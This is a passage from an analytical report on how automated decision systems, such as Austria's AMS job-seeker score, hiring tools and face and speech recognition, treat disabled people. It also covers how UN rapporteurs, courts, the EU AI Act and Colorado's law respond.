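Quinn found only "a handful" of formal complaints, official investigations or legal actions over AI systems that discriminated against disabled people. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Discusses Artificial Intelligence*, he told the Council that the prospect of challenging such treatment was practically zero. This plausibly explains the small number, since rejected applicants may not know that software scored them, let alone why they scored badly.

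But there would also be few complaints if this kind of discrimination were rare. Secrecy can explain why evidence is missing, but it doesn't show that the discrimination is common. Mobley's lawsuit against Workday has not yet settled whether even that one company's software discriminates.

Tests of deployed systems would be more informative than counts of complaints, and their results can be surprising. For example, the British model for benefit advances referred people who reported an illness much less often than others. This does not show that the model is fair to every disabled claimant, because "illness" covers conditions that may affect its scores differently.

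### How governments and civil society responded

Most of the governments whose statements are public welcomed the report. MFAT, New Zealand's foreign ministry, praised Quinn's work and noted that New Zealand and Mexico jointly lead the resolution that established his post. In DFAT's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur* (2022), Australia pointed to the benefits of AI, saying that many disabled Australians already use it for communication and reading. Australia was also drawing up a framework for using AI in its national disability insurance scheme. It encouraged other countries to pass strong discrimination and privacy laws and to consult disabled people.

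The British ambassador for human rights, Rita French, replied in *UN Human Rights Council 49* (2022) that the Equality Act 2010 already prohibits employers and service providers from discriminating, including when they use algorithms. A country may therefore not need a special AI law to make biased hiring software unlawful. But French's reply does not answer Quinn's concern about secrecy, because a law against discrimination is of little use to people who cannot find out that they were discriminated against.

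One speaker in the debate, whom UN Geneva's summary does not identify, regretted that the subject was remote from the lives of millions of people without food or water, let alone digital technology. Other speakers said that 80% of disabled people live in low-income countries, which strengthens the objection. Still, automated systems can affect people who do not own a computer. Quinn cites identity schemes that use fingerprints or faces to control access to schools, health care and voting. If the scanner does not work for somebody and there is no alternative, that person could lose access to all three.

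Civil society groups had mostly made their arguments before Quinn wrote the report. The Center for Democracy & Technology and its partners urged him to condemn automated benefit decisions that deprive disabled people of care or income. They reported that some Americans had successfully challenged such systems in court for being opaque and badly designed. Quinn shared the concern but asked governments only to "consider" a moratorium on the riskiest systems.

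Castan, Olivares Jones and Walker (2021) of Monash University in Australia recommended in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* that governments review systems already in use as well as new ones. The European Disability Forum (2021) also answered the questionnaire. When the report came out, the Forum publicised Quinn's conclusions that AI can be a force for good and that governments, companies and disability organisations need to work together to correct its harms.

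The UN has continued to discuss AI and disability. A background note by the United Nations (2025) for countries that have joined the Convention cites Quinn's report. The Nordic Welfare Centre's *AI for all* (2025) reports that his successor, Heba Hagrass, said at a UN event that AI offers new ways to remove barriers but also poses new threats. She has also recalled that computers and the internet created barriers that took disabled people 10 to 15 years to combat, according to UNRIC's *Building an accessible future for all*. This shows that Quinn's argument has influenced discussion at the UN, but not that any government or company changed a system because of it.

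### The UN reports on racial discrimination

Two other Special Rapporteurs have reported to the Council on racism and digital technology. E. Tendayi Achiume (2020), in *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies*, was more sceptical than Quinn about technical remedies. She wrote that "more perfect modelling" would not cure discrimination, because its roots are political, social and economic. Her successor, Ashwini K.P., reported in 2024 that regulation remained largely insufficient. The three reports differ most in how firmly they ask governments to act:

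| | Achiume (2020) | Quinn (2022) | Ashwini K.P. (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would better data be enough? | No, because discrimination has deeper social causes | No, because people also need accommodation, transparency and remedies | No, because a system with perfectly representative data can still have a biased design |
| Assessing the impact on human rights | Compulsory before public authorities adopt a system | Businesses should do it for all new AI tools | Compulsory for all AI, and complete before use |
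| Stopping the use of a system | Outright bans may be necessary until the risk is low enough | Governments should consider a moratorium on the riskiest systems | Governments should consider prohibiting systems with unacceptable risks |

The two reports on racism deal more clearly with proxies. Achiume correctly attributes the bias in the American health-care score to its use of medical costs as a stand-in for need. Ashwini K.P. gives the example of a lender using credit scores to measure risk. If past exclusion has lowered a racial group's scores, this measure can disadvantage the group even if the lender's data represent everyone. She points out that *over*representation can also harm a group. Police photograph databases in the United States contain disproportionately many Black people, which exposes more of them to false matches.

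On face recognition, Ashwini K.P. attributes more to training data than her evidence supports. She cites the *Gender Shades* audit for the claim that developers train gender classifiers on overwhelmingly white male faces, but the audit examined benchmarks, not the companies' training data. She also cites a study in which 90% of the people arrested through face recognition in Brazilian cities were of African descent. The study does not show how much of the disparity came from the software and how much from where police placed the cameras or whom they were looking for.

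Achiume and Ashwini K.P. want governments to collect more data by race and ethnicity, with safeguards such as letting people report their own identity. Achiume criticises European countries that prohibit such collection. Auditors need similar data on disability, though they would learn little from a single yes-or-no question about which conditions a system handles badly.

Reasonable accommodation has no exact equivalent in the reports on racism. Achiume rejects "colour-blind" policies and supports special measures for disadvantaged racial groups, but a government can design those measures using statistics about each group. Two blind applicants for the same job may need different adjustments, and an employer usually has to ask each of them what they need.

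## Disabled people in automated decisions and what the law requires

The Austrian job-seeker score is the best-documented case in Quinn's report. Its developers published one of the formulas, researchers have tested a rebuilt version, and the dispute over it was in the courts for five years. Quinn correctly wrote that the score rated disabled job seekers lower, but his evidence does not show that the employment agency gave them less help as a result. He cited Kayser-Bril's *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (2019), which described a system the agency was about to introduce. The agency never used it nationwide, though a pilot that started in late 2018 may have affected some people.

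### How the Austrian score worked

Around 2015, unemployment in Austria was rising faster than the budget for training and job schemes, according to Bachberger-Strolz in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*. The public employment service (AMS) wanted to spend the money where it would do the most good, so it hired a research company, Synthesis, to predict each client's chance of finding work.

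Three of the company's researchers, Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, published the formula for newly registered clients with complete records for the previous four years. It predicts whether someone will spend at least 90 of the next 210 days or so in a job without a public subsidy. The formula starts at 0.10 and adds a weight for each characteristic that applies. These are some of the weights:

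| Characteristic | Weight |
|---|---|
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Caring duties (counted only for women) | −0.15 |
| Finished an apprenticeship | +0.28 |
| Works in production | +0.17 |
| Employed for less than 75% of the past four years | −0.74 |
| Has been unemployed for 180 days or more at a stretch | −0.80 |

If the total is z, the predicted chance is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, little schooling, a steady record of service work and no impairment has a total of 0.10 and a predicted chance of 52%. A health impairment lowers his total to −0.57 and his predicted chance to 36%.

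The formula records impairment only as "yes" or "no". A programmer who uses a wheelchair and a bricklayer with a back injury therefore lose the same 0.67, although the bricklayer's impairment probably affects their work far more than the programmer's does.

The AMS planned to divide its clients into three groups. The high group would be people with a chance of employment above 66%. The low group would be people with less than a 25% chance, according to a separate formula, of working 180 days in the next two years. Everyone else would be in the middle group, which would get the most intensive support.

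A negative weight could therefore bring a disabled person more help. For example, a man under 30 who has finished an apprenticeship, works in production and has had one short spell of unemployment has a total of 1.20 and a chance of 77%, which puts him in the high group. A health impairment would lower his chance to 63% and probably move him to the middle group.

The deduction could also harm people by moving them from the middle group to the low one. Accounts differ on what they would have lost. The AMS said they could choose outside centres that offered at least twice as much support as its own advisers. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues expected them to get less help from the agency's programmes (*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, 2020). According to the trade publication PPC Land, court documents show that the low group could use 90% to 95% of the programmes but not the expensive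 specialised training.

### Why disability lowered the score

The AMS handles about 1.2 million cases a year. In its records, clients with health impairments had found unsubsidised work less often than similar clients without them, and the negative weight on health impairments comes from that difference.

Those outcomes partly reflect how employers behaved. An employer who rejects every deaf applicant lowers the success rate of people with impairments, and the model counts those rejections against the next deaf applicant. Allhutter and colleagues point out that the law lets the AMS collect data on employers' recruiting and hiring, but that the model used none. Its inputs also didn't show whether an employer had offered a disabled worker an adjustment, so it had the flaw one would expect from Quinn's argument about accommodation.

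Another problem was that the label counted only unsubsidised jobs, so a disabled person who found lasting work through a wage subsidy would appear in the data as a failure.

The formula also did not estimate how much a support programme would raise each person's chances, which the AMS needed to know to spend its money well. It gave lower scores to people who had already taken part in programmes, with deductions of 0.21 to 0.57. These deductions do not show that the programmes did harm, since the AMS probably sent people to them who were already struggling. The clinics in Washington State did try to predict benefit, and ranked patients by it.

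### The agency's defence

Austria's ombud for equal treatment questioned the AMS about the system in 2019. In its reply, *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), the AMS argued that the negative weights only translated what happens in the labour market into numbers. It said that advisers would discuss each score with the client and correct it if necessary, and that part of the budget would remain reserved for disabled people whatever their scores. It acknowledged that health impairment could matter under Austria's disability employment law but treated that law as outside the discussion.

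The agency's claim that the score captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market is partly fair, because hiding disabled people's lower chances could lead an agency to give them too little help. Allhutter and colleagues reply that the score could also help create the reality it predicts. If people in the low group get less training, fewer of them find work, and the next version of the model is trained on those results.

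The AMS also pointed to the score's accuracy. At least 80% of people in the high group met the target, and at most 15% of those in the low group found enough work despite the prediction. The agency admitted choosing the thresholds to reach this accuracy. Allhutter and colleagues list accuracy figures for men, women, migrants and some provinces, but not for disabled people.

An outside test of the version for young adults produced less favorable results. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it from published figures and used data on 678 job seekers in Vienna, keeping 30% of them for the test. The rebuilt model classified 67% of the test group correctly. But about two-thirds of the young people did not find enough work, so predicting failure for everyone would have been about as accurate.

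That test may misrepresent the original model. Achterhold and colleagues note that they obtained the weights by taking base-10 logarithms of published odds ratios, but the formula needs natural logarithms. If they did so, every weight was too small by a factor of 2.3, and a score of 66% in the rebuilt model would correspond to 82% in the original. Fewer people would then reach the high group than the AMS intended. The mistake would not affect the AUC, a modest 0.65, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks people.

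The researchers compared errors for men and women but not for disabled and non-disabled people. The closest evidence on disability is a 2021 study by Desiere and Struyven, cited by Achterhold and colleagues, of a tool used by the Flemish employment service in Belgium. The tool was more likely to predict long-term unemployment for disabled job seekers. It was more accurate overall than a simple rule but produced greater inequality in false alarms.

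### Five years in court

Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, effective from January 2021. It argued that the AMS had no legal basis for the score and that the score was prohibited automated decision-making. EU data protection law generally forbids fully automated decisions that seriously affect people.

A court ruled for Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) in December 2020, but a higher court overturned the ruling three years later. By then, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if it plays a decisive role in the lender's decision. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that Austria's Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS on 1 September 2025.

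The court distinguished the AMS score from the credit score because advisers had real authority over the result. PPC Land reports that advisers had to interview each client first, and that their training covered factors the model ignored, such as debts, housing and motivation. The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction, and managers could see whether an adviser routinely accepted the scores.

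The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendation. The court found no sign that AMS advisers would do so against their instructions. Records of how often advisers changed scores, and for which clients, would be better evidence than the instructions. The responsible ministry, BMASGK, had promised in *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019) that a recognised research institute would observe the system in practice and report regularly.

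The AMS won in court, but too late to use the system, because the ban had forced it to delete everything connected with the score in autumn 2020, at a cost of about €2.5 million, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Johannes Kopf, who heads the agency, said that it would not revive the project and that anyone building such a system today would probably use AI instead of regression.

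The judgment concerned data protection, so it did not settle whether the deduction for health impairment was discrimination. Catherine Barnard, a law professor at Cambridge, told Kayser-Bril that an adviser's power to overrule the score would not be a defence under EU discrimination law. She was commenting on the treatment of women, but her reasoning would also apply to disability. The AMS said the system complied with all anti-discrimination rules.

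### Résumés and speech

Tests of more recent systems suggest that language models can penalise applicants for signs of disability. Kate Glazko and colleagues at the University of Washington (2024) asked GPT-4 to compare a real academic résumé for a research job with six altered versions, each of which added a scholarship, an award and other achievements connected with a disability. They ran each comparison ten times. The added achievements should have been an advantage, but GPT-4 ranked the altered résumé first in only 15 of 60 comparisons, when about 30 would be expected if it had ignored the additions.

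When the researchers instructed a version of the model to avoid bias against disabled people, it ranked the altered résumé first in 37 of 60 comparisons. The improvement varied between disabilities. This result suggests that instructions can help, but the experiment used one person's résumé, one job and a model that OpenAI has since replaced. An employer choosing software in 2026 would need to repeat the test on that software with many résumés.

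Speech recognition provides better evidence that missing data is the cause. Speech impairments vary so much that a system trained on typical speakers may recognise almost nothing some people say. Jimmy Tobin and Katrin Tomanek (2021), two Google researchers, adapted a recogniser separately to each of 195 people with impaired speech. With 18 to 20 minutes of recordings, it became accurate enough to control household devices for 79% of them. With three or four minutes, it was accurate enough for 63%.

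Adding examples of the missing speech greatly reduced the errors, so this is close to the test that Suresh and Guttag's heart-attack example suggests. But 21% of the speakers still missed the target, and the result concerns short phrases, not job interviews.

Larger collections of speech from people with speech disabilities can help those who have not trained a system on their own voices. For a 2025 competition, the Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois supplied more than 400 hours of recordings from over 500 people with speech disabilities. The winning team's word error rate was 8.11%, and 12 of the 22 teams beat a widely used OpenAI recogniser. Even when the average error rate is low, the rate can be very high for people with the most severe impairments or with conditions that the collection barely covers.

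### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

Accurate speech recognition would solve only part of the problem in automated interviews. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and two partners filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had applied for promotion at the software company Intuit. The complaint was against Intuit and HireVue, which sells a video interview platform.

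According to the complaint, she asked for human-generated captions for the interview because automated ones might be wrong, but Intuit refused. It then rejected her and advised her to practise "active listening". The complaint alleges that HireVue's software works worse for deaf speakers and people with non-white accents. The claims rely on existing federal and state anti-discrimination laws, not on a law specific to AI.

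Both companies deny the allegations. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodation to all applicants, and HireVue said Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment in this case. If that is true, biased AI scoring cannot explain the rejection, but the claim about captions is unaffected. An applicant who cannot follow the questions is at a disadvantage even if a human assesses the answers.

The complaint therefore illustrates Quinn's distinction between biased data and a refusal to accommodate. It is an allegation, and weak evidence of how video interviews treat deaf people in general. A stronger test would compare the scores of equally qualified deaf and hearing applicants in the same interview, with and without adjustments.

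Quinn's warning about software that scores facial expressions was already out of date for HireVue, one of the best-known vendors, when he published it. The company had stopped analysing applicants' faces, a change it announced in January 2021. Other companies could still sell such software.

### Identity checks by face

Evidence on how facial recognition treats people with facial differences consists largely of individual experiences. In October 2025, *WIRED* reported on people with facial differences whom identity checks had failed to recognise. One was a woman in Connecticut with Freeman-Sheldon syndrome, which affects the muscles around the mouth. The licensing office's system repeatedly rejected her photograph.

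Such cases confirm that the problem Quinn described occurs outside the laboratory, but they don't show how often. They also don't show whether the systems lacked training photographs of similar faces or enforced a rule about how an acceptable photograph should look.

Organisations can reduce the harm from failed identity scans without knowing why the scans fail. If a bank or public office lets people prove their identity to a member of staff, a failed scan delays them but does not exclude them. Some conditions are so rare that no test will include people who have them, so organisations need an alternative to scanning even when a vendor reports low error rates.

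### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union has the most detailed law on training data. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that select job applicants, decide who can get essential public benefits or assess people's creditworthiness. A new version of the Austrian score would probably count as high-risk.

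Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test these systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Whether the data are representative depends on the system's purpose and on where and on whom organisations will use it. A developer could not assume that records of American applicants would be adequate for a hiring tool in Austria.

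The law does not specify how many examples are enough. If one applicant in 1,000 has a particular condition, a dataset of 100,000 records could match the population and still include only about 100 people with it, which may be too few. The phrase "sufficiently representative" could be read to require more data on such a group, but regulators and courts will have to decide when developers need it.

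Article 10 also requires developers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce them. This duty matters more in cases like the Austrian one, where a large and fairly complete set of records reflected unequal treatment by employers. But Article 10 does not limit how much error rates can differ between groups, and a developer can comply without achieving equal outcomes.

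The exception for sensitive data described earlier allows developers to use health data to look for bias against disabled people, but it does not require anyone to provide that data.

Developers of high-risk systems must also meet EU accessibility requirements. For example, a hiring test would have to work with a screen reader where those requirements apply. EU employment law separately requires reasonable accommodation, and did so long before the AI Act.

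### Limits on emotion recognition

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban also covers job applicants. An employer therefore cannot lawfully use software to judge an autistic applicant's enthusiasm from their face.

Under the guidelines, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it does not apply to software that guesses an applicant's mood from written answers. It also does not apply to a company that uses emotion recognition on its customers, although such a system can count as high-risk and the company has to tell them about it. Software that rates a person's speech as unclear without inferring an emotion also falls outside the ban, even though it can disadvantage disabled applicants.

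### The timetable

Article 10 does not yet bind developers. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments of July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and benefits, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the duties will generally not cover a system that was already on the market unless its developer significantly changes the design. A hiring product sold today could therefore stay outside Article 10 for years, though existing laws against discrimination still apply to it.

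### Colorado and the Council of Europe

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. The law focused more on outcomes than on the make-up of data. Developers had to document the training data and known risks. Organisations using a system had to assess its effects, tell people when AI was a substantial factor in a decision about them, and give reasons if the decision went against them.

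The 2024 act let people correct wrong personal data and appeal, but only the state's attorney general could enforce it. Lawmakers first set the act to take effect in February 2026, then postponed it to 30 June after companies lobbied for changes. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, arguing that it violated freedom of speech.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and takes effect once five have done so, including at least three of the Council's members. One article requires governments to take due account of the specific needs of disabled people. Another requires them to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI.

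The treaty covers public authorities, but each country can choose whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or take other measures to the same end. This flexibility makes it easier for countries to join but could leave some with much weaker protection against biased hiring software than others.

### Which of Quinn's recommendations governments adopted

The EU has come closest to following Quinn's recommendations, though several of the relevant duties do not apply yet. The table compares the main recommendations with EU law in December 2026.

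| Quinn's recommendation | EU law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consider suspending the riskiest systems, including face and emotion recognition | Bans emotion recognition at work and in education, and some uses of face recognition | Partly adopted |
| Make data more representative of disability | Requires sufficiently representative data for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Partly adopted, not yet in force |
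| Assess the effects of every new AI tool on disabled people | Will require public bodies and some companies to assess effects on fundamental rights | Partly adopted, not yet in force |
| Explain how systems work | Will give people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions | Partly adopted, not yet in force |
| Build reasonable accommodation into AI systems | Requires accessibility but leaves individual adjustments to other laws | Not adopted in the AI Act |
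| Buy only systems that comply with human rights | Includes accessibility in public purchasing rules, but has no general condition of this kind | Partly adopted |
| Provide effective remedies | Lets people complain to a regulator but creates no new right to compensation | Partly adopted |

The law matches Quinn's recommendations most closely on data and least closely on accommodation. A developer could satisfy Article 10 and sell an employer a well-tested interview system, and the employer could still refuse an applicant the captions they need. Other laws may forbid this, but the applicant has to know about them and act on them.

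The AI Act also falls short of Quinn's call for disability organisations to help audit risky systems before anyone uses them. It encourages developers to involve affected groups, but does not generally require those groups' participation or approval before a high-risk system can be sold.

Quinn also asked the UN committee on disability rights to consider issuing a general comment on AI. General comments interpret the Convention and guide governments and courts, but they are not binding as the Convention is. The committee's 2022 general comment on work and employment covers recruitment but is not devoted to AI. A separate one could explain when an employer should foresee that a tool will exclude disabled people, and what alternatives the employer should offer from the start.

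### Objections from industry and governments

Businesses in Colorado objected that the act was vague and expensive to follow, especially for small companies. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, argued that people can't always find out what caused a discriminatory outcome or who was responsible. The group preferred to strengthen existing civil rights laws.

A company can measure a disparity and offer an alternative test before anyone knows the cause, which can be hard to find, as the disputes over face recognition and welfare models show. Consumer and civil liberties groups supported the Colorado act because it gave people information they could use to challenge a decision. Stronger civil rights laws would provide that information only if they also made companies disclose more.

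The concern about small companies is stronger, because an employer with 20 staff cannot test a hiring model on people with dozens of conditions. The Colorado act exempted many employers with fewer than 50 staff from some duties if they used a system as its developer intended and did not train it on their own data. This division of work is reasonable because the developer can run one test for thousands of customers, but each employer still has to respond when an applicant asks for an adjustment.

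The European Commission justified postponing the high-risk duties partly by pointing out that the technical standards were not ready. Companies need to know what evidence a regulator will accept, but a delay gives them less reason to test their systems now. They can start testing before there is a common standard, since the Illinois speech project collected its recordings and ran its competition without one.

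The Trump administration made a different objection in a December 2025 executive order, which said Colorado's requirements might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. A law could do this if it demanded equal predictions for groups whose real outcomes differ. In the Austrian case, for example, raising every disabled client's score to match other people's might have hidden a need for help.

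An agency can avoid discrimination without falsifying a forecast. It could keep an accurate estimate of a person's chances of finding work under present conditions, separately estimate how much training or a workplace adjustment would improve them, and base its offer of help on the second estimate. The agency would then treat employers' refusal to hire disabled people as a reason to spend more on helping them rather than to withhold help.
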